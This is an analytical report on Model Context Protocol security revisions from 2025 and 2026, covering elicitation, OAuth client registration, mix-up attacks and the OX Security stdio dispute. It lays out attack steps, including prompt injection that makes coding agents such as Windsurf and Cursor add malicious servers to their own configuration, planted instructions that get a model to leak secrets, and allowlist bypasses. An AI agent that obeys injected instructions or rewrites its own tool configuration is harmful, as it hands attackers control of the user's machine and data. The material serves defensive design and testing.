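The maintainers made these client duties mandatory in the next revision, 2025-11-25. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), the November version of the page, clients MUST show which server is requesting the information. A tester can check this by connecting a server that sends a form. But the page doesn't specify which name to show. If a client displays the name the server gives itself, the weather server can call itself a GitHub login service. It would be safer to show the name the user gave the server when connecting it, or the server's web address.

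The November page also defines sensitive information, which the June page had left undefined. The ban covers secrets and credentials that "grant access or authorize transactions", such as passwords and payment details. Servers can decide for themselves whether to ask for names and email addresses. The June page's sample form had fields for a name, an email address and an age, so the maintainers had probably never meant to ban all personal data. The definition makes the rule easier to apply, but it doesn't cover questions about someone's health.

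The maintainers foresaw the misuse, since they prohibited servers from it when they introduced the feature. Five months later they added binding requirements for clients, which matter more against a dishonest server.

### Secrets go through the browser

The June rules made it difficult for servers that followed them to get credentials for other services. A server that reads a user's calendar, for example, needs a token for the calendar service. The June revision banned token passthrough, so the server could no longer forward the client's token. It also could not ask the user for a key in a form.

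Barbettini and Dawson (2025) proposed a solution in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* on 22 July, five weeks after the June revision. They warned that without a standard method, servers would use workarounds or ask for API keys in forms anyway. They also wanted to support payments, where a client that handled card details would have to meet the card industry's security rules.

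Their URL mode, which became part of the November revision, sends the user to a web page:

1. The calendar server tells the client that it needs the user's permission to read her calendar, and supplies the address of a page on its own site.
2. The client shows her the full address and asks whether to open it.
3. If she agrees, the client opens the page in a browser whose contents neither the client nor the model can inspect.
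4. The page checks who she is and sends her on to the calendar service, where she logs in and gives the MCP server permission.
5. The calendar service issues a token to the MCP server, which stores it under her identity and MUST NOT send it to the client.

The client detects right away that the user has agreed to open the page. In the November 2025 revision, it can detect that the user has finished logging in only if the server sends an optional notification. The July 2026 revision removed this notification, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, and the client now checks by repeating its original request.

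A password should be kept away from the client and the model because the client may write it to a log, and a planted instruction can cause the model to copy a secret from its input into a later tool call. The browser rule on the November page is specific enough to approve one of Apple's components for displaying web pages on an iPhone and reject another.

In URL mode, the server's operator still receives any API key the user enters on the page. A dishonest operator can also build a copy of GitHub's login page and send the user there. But in a browser the user can see the site's address, and a password manager usually won't fill in a GitHub password on the wrong domain. A form in a chat window generally offers neither protection.

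#### Rules for addresses

Several rules in the November revision cover attacks that use the address itself.

| Rule | Attack |
|---|---|
| Clients MUST NOT fetch the page or its metadata in advance | An address that makes the client contact an internal system before the user has agreed |
| Clients MUST show the full address and SHOULD highlight the domain | A familiar name at the start of an address that belongs to the attacker |
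| Clients SHOULD warn about suspicious addresses, such as those with Punycode, an encoding for non-Latin letters in domain names | A domain that looks like a well-known one because some of its letters come from another alphabet |
| Servers MUST NOT send an address that already gives access to a protected resource | A malicious client that uses the address to impersonate the user |
| Clients SHOULD NOT make links in a form clickable | A server that puts a link in a form to avoid the consent step |

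Two of these protections are weaker than Barbettini and Dawson intended. Their proposal allowed only HTTPS addresses, and only in the field meant for them. In the revision, servers SHOULD use HTTPS outside development and SHOULD NOT put clickable addresses in forms, but a dishonest server can ignore both rules. The elicitation page doesn't require clients to reject non-HTTPS addresses, although the mcp-remote flaw had shown in July 2025 the danger of opening whatever a server supplies.

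#### Alice's link and Bob's account

URL mode also allows an attack on users of an honest server. The Model Context Protocol elicitation page describes it with two users, Alice and Bob. In the calendar case, Alice asks the server for something that requires calendar access and receives a link. She sends the link to Bob, who uses the same server. Bob thinks he is connecting his own account, so he logs in to the calendar service and approves. The server treats the approval as Alice's and stores Bob's token under her name. She can then read his calendar through the server.

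Bob would see nothing wrong with the address, because the server and the login page are both genuine. Only the server can prevent the attack, and it MUST ensure that the person who completes the login is the one who started the request. The specification suggests linking first to the server's own site, which compares the account logged in on the browser with the account that started the request. A tester with two accounts can check whether a server does this.

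Barbettini and Dawson's example linked directly to GitHub's login page. Their proposal required the server to verify the user at both the beginning and the end, but a developer who copied the example and overlooked that requirement would have exposed users to Alice's attack.

### The question as a result

Until July 2026, a server could ask the user a question during a tool call, but the connection then had to stay open until the user answered. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* says that this wait may be unbounded and that load balancers with short time limits may cut the connection before the user answers.

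Load balancers caused a second problem. A large service runs many copies of its server, and the load balancer passes each request to one of them. If the copies share no memory, the user's answer may reach a copy that has no record of the question. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, lists workarounds such as routing each user to the same copy or giving all the copies a shared store. Both bring back the complexity that operators of stateless servers want to avoid.

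Supabase, which hosts databases, is one such operator. Its head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, said in the Model Context Protocol release post that elicitation had been on the company's roadmap for a while, but because its server runs statelessly, "it wasn't something we could do easily". He wants to use elicitation to have users confirm the cost of a new project before the server creates it, and to have them confirm queries that would delete data. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, said in the same post that the new revision lets it support elicitation at enterprise scale.

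Parameshwaran's statement is specific and fits what Körbächer says about the old design, although companies quoted in a launch announcement can be expected to praise the launch. The statement also means that a decision about connections weakened safety, because for 13 months after the maintainers introduced elicitation, some operators of remote servers found it hard to ask users before deleting their data.

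The July revision ends the first request before the user answers. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the deletion now works like this:

1. The client calls the deletion tool.
2. The server finds the three files and returns a result marked `input_required`, which contains its question. It may add a string called `requestState`, in which it records how far it has got. The request is now over.
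3. The client asks the user.
4. The client sends the original call again with her answer and the unchanged string.
5. Any copy of the server can read the string and finish the job.

The server no longer has to wait, or to remember the user between the two calls.

#### Protecting the server's notes

The new design introduces a risk because the server's record of its progress now passes through the client. Körbächer describes a string which records that the server is at step one, before confirmation, and has three files to delete. A malicious client changes the step to two and substitutes a system file. The server then treats the deletion as already approved and deletes that file.

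Under the revision, servers MUST treat the string as if an attacker controlled it. If the string affects access or what the server does, they MUST protect it against changes and reject any string that fails the integrity check. One method is an HMAC, a code that the server computes from the string and a secret key. A client that alters the string can't compute the matching code without the key.

An attacker could still reuse a valid string, so the server SHOULD include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a summary of the original request. Another user then can't present the string, and nobody can attach it to a different call. But the same user could send it twice before it expires, so a server that redeems a gift card, for example, MUST keep its own record of which strings it has accepted.

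The maintainers' first public example did not meet this standard. Their May post announcing the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) illustrated a question about deleting three files with a `requestState` encoded in base64. Anyone can decode the string, which contains a step number and three file names but no integrity code. The example in the final specification is marked as protected. The redesign is safe if servers are careful, but they must now do cryptographic work that the old design did not require for a simple confirmation.

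The same revision requires servers to ask questions only while handling a client's request, a practice earlier revisions had recommended. The maintainers say this means "a user is never prompted out of nowhere". The rule helps the user see why a question has appeared, but it would barely hinder the weather server, which can wait for the next forecast request.

### Sampling, from approval to deprecation

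Sampling, which predates elicitation, also lets a server send the client a request, in this case to run a prompt on the user's language model. The launch overview required users to approve every sampling request, while the feature page only recommended letting them refuse. In the 2024 diagram of the process, the user reviews the prompt before the model receives it and reviews the model's response before the server receives it.

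In November 2025 the maintainers let servers include tools in a sampling request. When the model calls a tool, the server typically runs it and sends the result in a new sampling request, and the cycle repeats until the model has an answer. If a task takes five such requests and the host follows the 2024 diagram each time, the user has ten texts to review. The sampling page for that revision still makes approval a SHOULD, and it recommends limiting the number of cycles but doesn't specify a number.

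The November revision also narrowed sampling by discouraging the option that let a server ask for the prompt to include context from the user's other servers.

Less than five months later, a maintainer proposed deprecating sampling. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) gave low adoption and complexity as the main reasons. Few clients supported sampling, partly because a correct implementation needed human approval, model selection, security measures and now the tool cycle. Van Gent called it the most security-sensitive of the three features because attackers could use it for prompt injection and data theft, but he listed this as a benefit of removal rather than the motive.

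The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling, but the feature will stay in the specification for at least another year. Servers can still request sampling inside an `input_required` result. The old way of requesting it fails on connections that use the new revision, according to the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK documentation.

The recommended replacement for the deprecated feature is for servers to call a model provider directly, using their own accounts. This protects the user's model from dishonest servers, but the host no longer sees the prompt or the response, so it can't ask the user to approve them. A server that already holds the user's files can send them to a model provider without any dialog appearing.

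### Do users read the questions?

A confirmation prompt protects users only if they read it. Neither the elicitation pages nor the proposals on URL mode and sampling cite evidence that people do.

The evidence on approval dialogs in general is weak. Invariant gave no figures for its claim that many users choose "Always Allow". Anthropic's switch to auto mode in Claude Code suggests that it doesn't want to depend on users approving each step, though convenience alone could explain the switch.

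Even a developer's own data on approval rates would be hard to interpret. If 98 of 100 requests are harmless, a user who reads every dialog carefully approves 98%, and a user who reads none approves 100%. A better test would mix a few harmful requests into ordinary work and count how many people refuse them. For elicitation, the test should include forms requesting information that the server has no reason to collect.

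Elicitation might hold people's attention better than tool approvals, because a server can save its questions for costly or irreversible steps, as Supabase plans to do. But it may also add to the fatigue. In the deletion example, the user approves the tool call and then has to confirm the deletion, and she could easily mistake the second dialog for a repeat of the first. Since July 2026, the client's retry has formally been a new request. The page on multi round-trip requests doesn't specify whether the host should ask her to approve the tool call again, though most users would probably find a third dialog absurd.

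A dishonest server can exploit fatigue by repeating its question until the user gives in, as attackers have done with login confirmations on phones. Both 2025 revisions recommended that clients limit the rate of elicitation requests. The July version of the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) page omits that recommendation, and the new page on multi round-trip requests explicitly allows servers to prompt the user repeatedly until they have what they need. Körbächer points out that nothing in the protocol stops a server from asking forever, and advises server developers to set a limit. That helps against accidental loops, but only the client can limit malicious ones. The July rules allow this, because servers MUST NOT assume that a client will answer or try again. A client could therefore stop showing a server's questions after the user's second refusal, but the specification doesn't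 recommend it.

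## Client identity and issuer checks: November 2025 and July 2026

A user usually has to log in before a protected remote server can send her any questions. The authorization server's login page names the application requesting access, and she decides whether to allow it largely by that name. The June 2025 revision settled how a client finds the authorization server, but left open how the authorization server could get any information about a client it had not encountered before.

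### An application nobody has registered

Client developers can't register with every authorization server in advance, because MCP users choose which servers to connect to, often by pasting a server's address into the client. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post on client registration, written before the November 2025 revision, some developers had registered with a select few authorization servers.

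The authorization server needs the client's name to show on the consent page, and a return address to which the browser will take the authorization code after login. If the server can't trust these, a malicious program can call itself Claude Desktop and collect the code for the user's account.

Dynamic Client Registration, which RFC 7591 defines and the March 2025 revision recommended, has the client supply its own name and redirect URI, and the authorization server has no evidence for either. An attacker can register as Claude Desktop with a redirect URI on their own website.

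The method also creates work for operators. Each installation registers separately, so someone who uses Claude Desktop on a Windows machine and a Mac creates two records, and an administrator may find thousands for a single application. Anyone can add records without logging in, so an attacker can try to overload the database. Old records are also hard to retire. To tell a client that its identifier has expired, the authorization server would have to redirect the browser to a return address it no longer treats as valid, and attackers could exploit that redirect.

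### An identifier that is a web address

Revision 2025-11-25 introduced Client ID Metadata Documents, a method that the social network Bluesky already used. It works like this:

1. The application's developer publishes a short file at an HTTPS address. The file contains the application's name, its permitted return addresses, and the address of the file itself.
2. The client gives that address as its identifier when it opens the login page.
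3. The authorization server fetches the file. It MUST check that the identifier in the file matches the address exactly, and that the file lists the return address in the request.
4. The authorization server shows the name on the consent page, and the login continues as before.

With Client ID Metadata Documents, the authorization server has no registrations to store, and every copy of the application shares one identifier. In the November 2025 revision, clients and authorization servers SHOULD support this method, while support for dynamic client registration dropped from SHOULD to MAY.

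The July 2026 revision deprecates dynamic registration but adds a requirement that clients using it state whether they are web applications or native ones, such as desktop programs (Model Context Protocol, *Client Registration*, 2026). If a client doesn't state its type, authorization servers that follow OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, assume it is a web application and may reject a return address on the user's own machine. Deprecated features must remain in the specification for at least twelve months, so under the release calendar the maintainers could first remove dynamic registration in the revision planned for 28 September 2027.

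Its replacement, the metadata document proposal, isn't a finished standard either. Parecki and Smith (2026) were still revising it as an Internet-Draft in November 2026, and both MCP revisions refer to the October 2025 edition.

A metadata document proves that whoever controls a web address has approved a name and a list of return addresses. An attacker therefore can't combine Anthropic's file with a return address on his own website. But he can publish a file on his own domain that calls his program Claude Desktop, and that file will pass the authorization server's validation. To protect users, authorization servers MUST clearly display the hostname of the return address, which would be the attacker's. They MAY also accept only domains on an approved list, or check a domain's age and reputation.

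Fetching the file is risky for the authorization server because a stranger supplies the address, which could point to an administration page inside the operator's own network. The Model Context Protocol authorization page for November 2025 describes this risk but only recommends, with a SHOULD, that authorization servers consider it.

### Programs on the user's own machine

A desktop application typically receives its authorization code at a `localhost` address, which points to whatever program is listening on the user's computer. The November page explains how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker's program runs on the user's computer, gives the genuine application's file as its identifier, and listens at a local return address. The authorization server fetches the genuine file, and the consent page shows the genuine application's name. When the user approves, the attacker's program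 receives the code.

PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the login, as in the confused deputy attack. Displaying the return address doesn't help much either, since the real application would also show `localhost`. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), metadata documents "cannot prevent" this impersonation by themselves. Authorization servers SHOULD show an extra warning when all of a client's return addresses are local, but users of legitimate desktop applications will see that warning too.

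The attacker must first get a program onto the user's machine, where it could probably do a good deal of harm anyway. Impersonation also lets the attacker request access to services the user has never connected.

The maintainers' blog post suggests a stronger check. The user would log in to a service run by the application's maker, which would sign a short-lived statement vouching for the application, and the authorization server would verify the signature. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration with Trusted Issuer Credentials* points out that RFC 7591 already defines such a "software statement". The check would make an attack harder but might not prevent it, since a malicious program might imitate the maker's login as well. In the long term, the maintainers hope that operating systems will vouch for the programs they run. Under both revisions, authorization servers MAY require this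 kind of attestation, so most desktop applications can continue without it.

### Permissions as the user needs them

The November revision also let a server gradually request scopes, which are OAuth's named permissions. For example, the user with the project tracker might want her assistant only to read her tasks.

1. The tracker's server refuses the client's first request and names the scope for reading tasks. The client asks her for that scope alone.
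2. A week later, she tells the assistant to close a task. The server replies with status code 403 (Forbidden) and names the scope for changing tasks.
3. The client opens the authorization server's page again. She approves the additional scope, and the client repeats the call.

This gives some protection against prompt injection. If a planted instruction tells the model to close all her tasks during the first week, the token doesn't allow it, and she sees an unexpected consent page. The page comes from the authorization server, so neither a badly designed host dialog nor a malicious MCP server can change its wording.

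Most of these rules are recommendations (SHOULD). If the server specifies no scopes, the client SHOULD request every scope in the server's metadata. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that list is meant to cover only basic use, but a developer who lists every scope will make the user approve them all at first login.

Since the July 2026 revision, the client combines newly required scopes with all those it requested before, so that approving one action doesn't cancel approval of another. But no step in the flow removes a scope. Once a user has allowed the assistant to close one task, a planted instruction to close the others no longer produces a consent page.

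The July page also lets a server work out the scopes a call needs from its arguments. This seems to help with the problem Sam Morrow had described at GitHub, where one tool reads both public and private repositories.

### When the employer consents

Enterprise-managed authorization removes the consent page. Parecki (2025) proposed it on 4 June 2025 in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) presents it as part of the November revision, but it is an optional extension, and the Model Context Protocol changelog for that revision doesn't list it. The maintainers declared the extension stable on 18 June 2026.

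With the extension, an employee's connection to the tracker goes as follows:

1. She logs in to her AI application through the company's identity provider.
2. The client asks the identity provider for a signed statement that she may use the tracker's server through this client. The provider checks the company's policy, which may depend on her department or role, and refuses if the policy doesn't allow it.
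3. The client presents the statement to the tracker's authorization server, which validates it and issues an ordinary access token.

The Model Context Protocol's Python SDK documentation describes the result for the user as "No browser, no consent screen, no dynamic registration."

Companies have good reasons to want this. The IETF draft behind the extension explains that in the usual flow, the two applications connect directly and the identity provider can't see the connection. An employee might give an AI application access to the company's files without the security team ever learning of it, or connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. When she leaves, somebody has to revoke her access at each service.

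Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* claims that revocation at the identity provider takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients". This is probably optimistic. The provider can refuse to sign new statements at once, but an access token that the tracker's authorization server has already issued may work until it expires, unless the tracker learns of the revocation another way.

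Okta, Parecki's employer, was the first identity provider to support the extension. The June announcement also listed Claude, Visual Studio Code and seven servers, including those from Atlassian, Figma and Supabase, as supporting it.

#### The launch principle

The November 2024 overview stated that users must consent to and understand all access to their data. If this principle is taken literally, the extension abandons it for the connection itself. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes the earlier arrangement, in which an administrator enabled a connector and each employee then authorized it. The extension removes the employee's step.

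The Agentic AI Foundation argues that in a company "asking each user to consent is the wrong model". This is largely right for data that belongs to the company. An employee does not own the sales records, and a security team can judge an unfamiliar server better than a new employee who is shown ten consent pages on her first morning. The argument is weaker for a work mailbox or a private chat with a colleague, which may contain things the employee would not want an assistant to read.

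Asking for consent also served to make users aware of what the assistant can reach. An employer can give permission on an employee's behalf, but that doesn't make the employee aware of the access. The extension's overview lists five duties for clients, none of which is to tell the employee which servers are now connected.

The extension affects the risk of the lethal trifecta because every server the administrator has allowed for an employee's group is available when she first logs in. If she connected servers herself, she might never add the one that can send data out. The administrator may therefore assemble the dangerous combination for hundreds of people at once, but could also prevent it for all of them, which no employee can do. The extension covers only the connection, so a host can still ask the employee before each tool call.

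### The mix-up attack

A client that connects to many MCP servers also deals with many authorization servers, and since June 2025 these can be anywhere on the web. In a mix-up attack, the operator of one authorization server tricks the client into handing over an authorization code that an honest server issued.

Suppose the user has connected her AI application to the project tracker, whose authorization server is `login.tracker.example`. She then adds a recipe server run by an attacker, who has his own authorization server at `login.recipes.example`.

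1. The client reads the recipe server's metadata, creates a PKCE secret and opens the login page at `login.recipes.example`.
2. That page immediately forwards her browser to the tracker's real login page. The attacker copies the client's identifier, return address and PKCE challenge into the new request, but asks for access to the tracker.
3. She sees a genuine page with the name of her own application and approves. If the tracker remembers her earlier approval, it may skip the page.
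4. The tracker's authorization server sends a code to the client's return address.
5. The client believes that the code came from `login.recipes.example`, so it sends the code there, together with the PKCE verifier.
6. The attacker presents both to the tracker's authorization server and receives a token for her tasks.

PKCE fails here because the client gives the attacker the verifier. Naming the intended MCP server in the request doesn't help, since the attacker can replace the name when he forwards the browser. Everything on the page is correct, though an attentive user might wonder why a recipe server needs her tracker login.

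Metadata documents make the second step easier for the attacker. With dynamic registration, each authorization server issues the client a separate identifier, so the attacker has to find or obtain one that the tracker will accept. A client with a metadata document uses the same identifier with every authorization server.

Metadata documents also rule out one of the two standard defences, in which a client uses a different return address for each authorization server so that it can tell where a code came from. Lauber (2026) points out in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* that a metadata document is a fixed file and can't list a return address for every authorization server the client may use. When the maintainers recommended this method of registration in November 2025, they did not yet require the other defence.

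### The issuer check

The other defence is RFC 9207, which the IETF published in 2022. Under RFC 9207, each authorization server includes its issuer identifier, a web address that serves as its name, in the reply that carries the authorization code.

In the July 2026 revision, the client MUST record the expected issuer, `https://login.recipes.example` in this example, before it opens the login page. The reply in the fourth step contains a different issuer, `https://login.tracker.example`, so the client MUST reject it before sending the code anywhere. The attacker can't alter the issuer name because the reply goes from the tracker through her browser to the client without passing through his server.

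An attacker might try to give the tracker's name as his own in his metadata. To prevent this, clients must check that the issuer in the metadata matches the address they fetched it from. The comparison between the recorded name and the name in the reply is strict, so even a trailing slash on only one of them counts as a difference.

What the client does depends on whether the authorization server's metadata promises a name and whether the reply contains one.

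| Metadata promises a name | Reply contains a name | Client's action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the reply |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continue |

The client looks for the promise in the metadata of the server it expects a response from. In the attack, that server belongs to the attacker, who will leave the promise out. Only the last two rows then apply, so the outcome depends on whether the tracker's authorization server sends its name. If it doesn't, the client continues and the attack succeeds, even though the client has followed every rule.

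The specification says authorization servers SHOULD send the name, but does not require it. Lauber explains that some do not send it yet, and a client that required it could not connect to them. The maintainers expect to change the SHOULD to a MUST, in the March 2027 revision at the earliest. Some products already send the name, including Duende Software's IdentityServer, a toolkit for building authorization servers, which does so by default (Duende Software, 2026). But many login services exist independently of MCP, and their operators may not read its specification.

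Lauber warns that some hosts pass only the authorization code from the browser to their SDK. If the authorization server has advertised that it will also send its issuer identifier, the updated SDK will reject those logins until the host's developer passes the identifier along too.

The check came after public warnings. In *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, the security researcher felixbillieres describes reporting a related attack to Anthropic. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate because an issue in MCP's public repository already asked for mandatory issuer validation. According to the researcher, Anthropic agreed that the attack was viable but had no patch at the time of writing, around February 2026. Lauber's proposal followed on 25 March and took effect in July.

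Descope praises the six authorization proposals in the July revision because none introduces a "novel security idea". Reusing a tested standard was sensible. But because the standard already existed, the maintainers could have required clients to make this comparison in November 2025, when they made metadata documents the recommended method.

### Credentials stay with their issuer

The July revision adds a related rule for clients that store an identifier, and perhaps a secret, from an authorization server. An attacker who gains control of the tracker's metadata could replace the address of its authorization server with the address of his own. A client that stores its credentials under the tracker's name might then send them to the attacker.

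Clients MUST therefore store such credentials under the issuer that issued them, MUST NOT use them with another authorization server, and MUST register again if the authorization server changes. If the credentials were pre-registered, the client SHOULD report an error instead of trying them with the new server. A tester can check this behavior by changing the authorization server address in a test server's metadata and seeing whether the client still sends its old client ID.

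Identifiers based on metadata documents are exempt because they are public web addresses that any authorization server can look up. The client can present the same one after a change without registering again.

### The claim that OAuth 2.1 became mandatory

The published July 2026 revision contains no general requirement to use OAuth 2.1 and OpenID Connect (OIDC), although a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, says that the release candidate "introduces OAuth 2.1 + OIDC as a requirement".

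Authorization is still OPTIONAL in the July revision, as it has been in every revision since March 2025, and for implementations that use HTTP, following the authorization page is still a SHOULD rather than a MUST.

The guide may be referring to the rules that apply only if a team supports authorization. In that case, the authorization server MUST implement OAuth 2.1, which is still an IETF draft. The server MUST also publish its metadata in at least one of two formats, and clients MUST be able to read both. One of the formats comes from OpenID Connect, but servers don't have to use it. All of these requirements were already in the November revision.

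The error could lead a company choosing servers to assume that any server built for the July revision checks its callers. An administrator can check whether a server does this by sending it a request without a token. A protected server will reject the request with status code 401, and an open one will answer it.

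## Local command execution: the April 2026 dispute over the stdio transport

Token and issuer checks protect only remote servers. For a local server, the client starts whatever program its configuration names. On 15 April 2026, OX Security, a company that sells software security tools, published a report describing this behavior as a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. Anthropic had already told OX Security that the behavior was intended.

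### How a configuration entry becomes a running program

A host typically keeps a list of the user's local servers in a configuration file. Each entry contains a command (the program to start), its arguments, and sometimes credentials. The host starts a server like this:

1. It reads the entry and passes it to an MCP SDK.
2. The SDK has the operating system start the program with those arguments.
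3. The client sends the program a message and waits for a reply.
4. If no valid reply comes, the client reports an error.

The error comes too late to prevent harm. If the entry names a program that deletes files, the files may be gone before the message appears. In flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blogger who promotes his own security gateway for AI agents objects that the client runs the program before validating it. But a client can't test whether a program is an MCP server without running it. Checking beforehand would require other evidence, such as a list of approved programs or a publisher's signature.

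A user who writes the entry herself takes about the same risk as if she had typed the command. The risk grows when somebody else can write the entry. Cantina, a security firm, lists three conditions for an attack: code that starts a program from a supplied command, a way for untrusted input to reach that code, and a client with enough permissions to do damage. The SDK meets the first condition by design, while the other two depend largely on the product built with it.

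Cursor once met all three conditions. According to an advisory that Cantina cites, a planted instruction could make Cursor's agent add a server to the configuration file, and the editor would then run the attacker's command. Cursor then stopped the agent from writing to such files without approval.

### How OX found the flaws

The researchers began with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users add a local MCP server by typing a command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that they entered an ordinary system command instead. GPT Researcher returned an error, but the command had already run. They first blamed an adapter from LangChain, the maker of a popular agent framework, and then traced the behavior to the official MCP SDK.

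OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that its researchers then looked for other products that passed outside input to the same code, and found six live platforms with real users where they could run commands. One was Letta AI, a service for building agents with memory. Its settings page offered only remote servers, but its source code also accepted local ones. The researchers intercepted their own request to the service, changed the server type to stdio, and added a command, which ran on Letta's production machines.

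LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, was easier to attack because it gave a session token to anyone who asked. OX reported this on 11 January 2026 and received a direct acknowledgement on 18 March. In all, OX made more than 30 disclosures to vendors and maintainers.

### Four families of attack

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the flaws into four families. In the first, the attacker enters a command on a settings page. Some of these pages require no login, and one product requires a login but lets anyone register. Running the software only on one's own machine isn't a complete defence, because visiting a malicious web page could make a local copy of GPT Researcher run a command.

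The second family gets around an allowlist, a list of programs the product permits. Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, allowed only a few common launchers. One of those launchers has an option that runs any command passed as an argument, so the researchers put their command there.

The third uses prompt injection to make a coding assistant change its own MCP configuration. In Windsurf, another AI code editor, a hostile web page could make the agent add a server, which started without further action by the user. The other assistants OX tested asked for approval at least once.

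Letta belongs to the fourth family, in which stdio is missing from the settings page but the program behind the page still accepts it.

Many of these flaws have a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The advisory lists twelve, two more than OX's original announcement.

| Family | Products with a CVE number | Products OX marks as patched |
|---|---|---|
| Command entered in settings | GPT Researcher, LiteLLM, Agent Zero, LangBot, Fay, Bisheng, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat | LiteLLM, Bisheng |
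| Allowlist bypass | Upsonic, Flowise | None, though Upsonic added a warning |
| Prompt injection | Windsurf | None |
| Hidden stdio support | DocsGPT | DocsGPT |

The announcement, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, has a different fourth family, malicious listings in MCP server marketplaces. OX submitted a harmless test version of such a server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it. The finding is serious, but changing how stdio starts a program would not by itself fix the problem, because a user who installs a malicious server runs the attacker's code even if the command that starts it looks normal.

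### How many systems were exposed?

OX's announcement gives three figures: more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

The first figure is apparently a sum of download counts. According to flyingpenguin, the official Python SDK had 73 million downloads, LiteLLM (a gateway to language models) 57 million, and FastMCP (a framework for building MCP servers) 22 million, for a total of 152 million. FastMCP depends on the SDK, so one installation can add two downloads to the total. Many downloads also come from developers who build servers and never use the client code that starts other programs. The total shows how widely the component has spread, but it is a poor estimate of how many systems an attacker could take over.

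The second figure, 7,374 servers, is OX's count from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. A server's presence there shows that outsiders can reach it. Whether they can also run a command on it depends on the product, its version and its settings. The count of 915 public LangFlow instances is more informative, because OX showed that an outsider could take over LangFlow without logging in.

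The announcement includes no calculation for the figure of 200,000, and "up to" makes it an upper limit. The figure may be right, but it is much weaker evidence than the researchers' success in running commands on the six platforms.

OX has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. In the same announcement, it tells customers that its products now detect unsafe stdio configurations in their code. That interest doesn't cast doubt on the individual flaws, several of which the vendors fixed. Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team audited its own MCP server after reading the advisory, thought it was well reported but that the technical finding was narrower than the headline.

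### Anthropic's reply

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Flyingpenguin quotes one reply, in which Anthropic said that launching a program is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". ITPro quotes another, in which Anthropic did not consider the report a valid vulnerability because an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic also held that developers were responsible for sanitizing the input, according to OX's summary in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*.

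The argument about file changes applies only to the third family, in which a coding assistant edits a configuration file on the user's machine. It probably concerned Anthropic's own Claude Code, one of the assistants for which OX's advisory lists a rejected report. Even there it is only partly convincing because, according to the advisory, users may approve an edit without knowing what it contains. The argument doesn't apply to Windsurf, which didn't require approval of the new server.

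On a web platform such as Letta, the attacker is the person who adds the server, and the command runs on someone else's machine. A confirmation dialog would not stop the attack, because the attacker would be the one approving it. For these cases, Anthropic has to rely on its other defence, that developers must not pass untrusted input to a function that starts programs.

That is a reasonable rule, and others gave similar answers. LangChain told OX that the application's author must validate untrusted input, and FastMCP said that stdio starts a process by design. But The Hacker News (2026) lists five earlier flaws as having the same cause, including one in MCP Inspector, the project's own testing tool. If developers that close to the protocol could make this mistake, a rule that relies on every developer avoiding it will often fail.

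Some vendors replied that they run the commands in a sandbox, where an attacker can't reach other customers' data. OX accepts this but points out that the attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise their own traffic.

#### The changed security policy

After OX's first report, Anthropic updated the security policy, advising developers to use MCP adapters with caution, especially those for stdio. According to ITPro, the policy makes developers responsible for securing their own code. The SDK continued to start programs as before.

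Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, a summary of the project's rules for reporting vulnerabilities, explains that a malicious local server can already run code because the client has started it, and that a malicious client already controls the server it started. The SDK therefore doesn't protect either from the other, and its stdio transport "is not a sandbox". Reports remain in scope if an attacker can reach the affected SDK code through a remote transport or escape from a sandbox.

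This is a sensible boundary between a client and a server, but it doesn't settle OX's case. On the web platforms, the attacker was a third party who had chosen the command. The client was not malicious, and the command didn't have to start an MCP server.

Most coverage treated the refusal as Anthropic's decision alone, although Tom's Hardware points out that the company had donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The project's maintainers did not dispute what stdio does. Their meeting notes of 31 March 2026, which Cantina quotes, describe it as "arbitrary local binary execution".

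### Would OX's proposals have worked?

According to flyingpenguin, OX proposed four changes and Anthropic declined them all. OX claimed that a single change to the official SDKs would instantly protect every product built on them, but each vendor would still have to install the new SDK and adapt its product.

An allowlist in the SDK would block the crudest attacks, such as an entry that directly names a program for deleting files. But OX's researchers bypassed Flowise's allowlist in one step, and an SDK allowlist would have the same weakness. Developers commonly start local MCP servers with general-purpose launchers such as Python, which can run almost any code. Removing those launchers from the list would stop many legitimate servers from working, so the SDK would also have to check the arguments passed to each launcher.

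Execution from a manifest is more promising. A server's publisher would declare the command in a file in advance, and the client would run only declared commands. A visitor to a web platform could then choose a server but not type a command. This would stop the first and fourth families if the platform controlled which manifests it accepted. Otherwise an attacker could publish a malicious server with a valid manifest, so OX also wanted marketplaces to require manifests signed by verified developers. Cantina recommends a similar arrangement that companies can build without changing the SDK. Users choose from a catalogue of approved servers, and the platform looks up the command.

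Programmers who write their own servers are harder to accommodate. They need to run unpublished programs, and they often change the command several times a day. A strict manifest rule would get in their way, and any exception for local development would have to be one that an attacker couldn't use.

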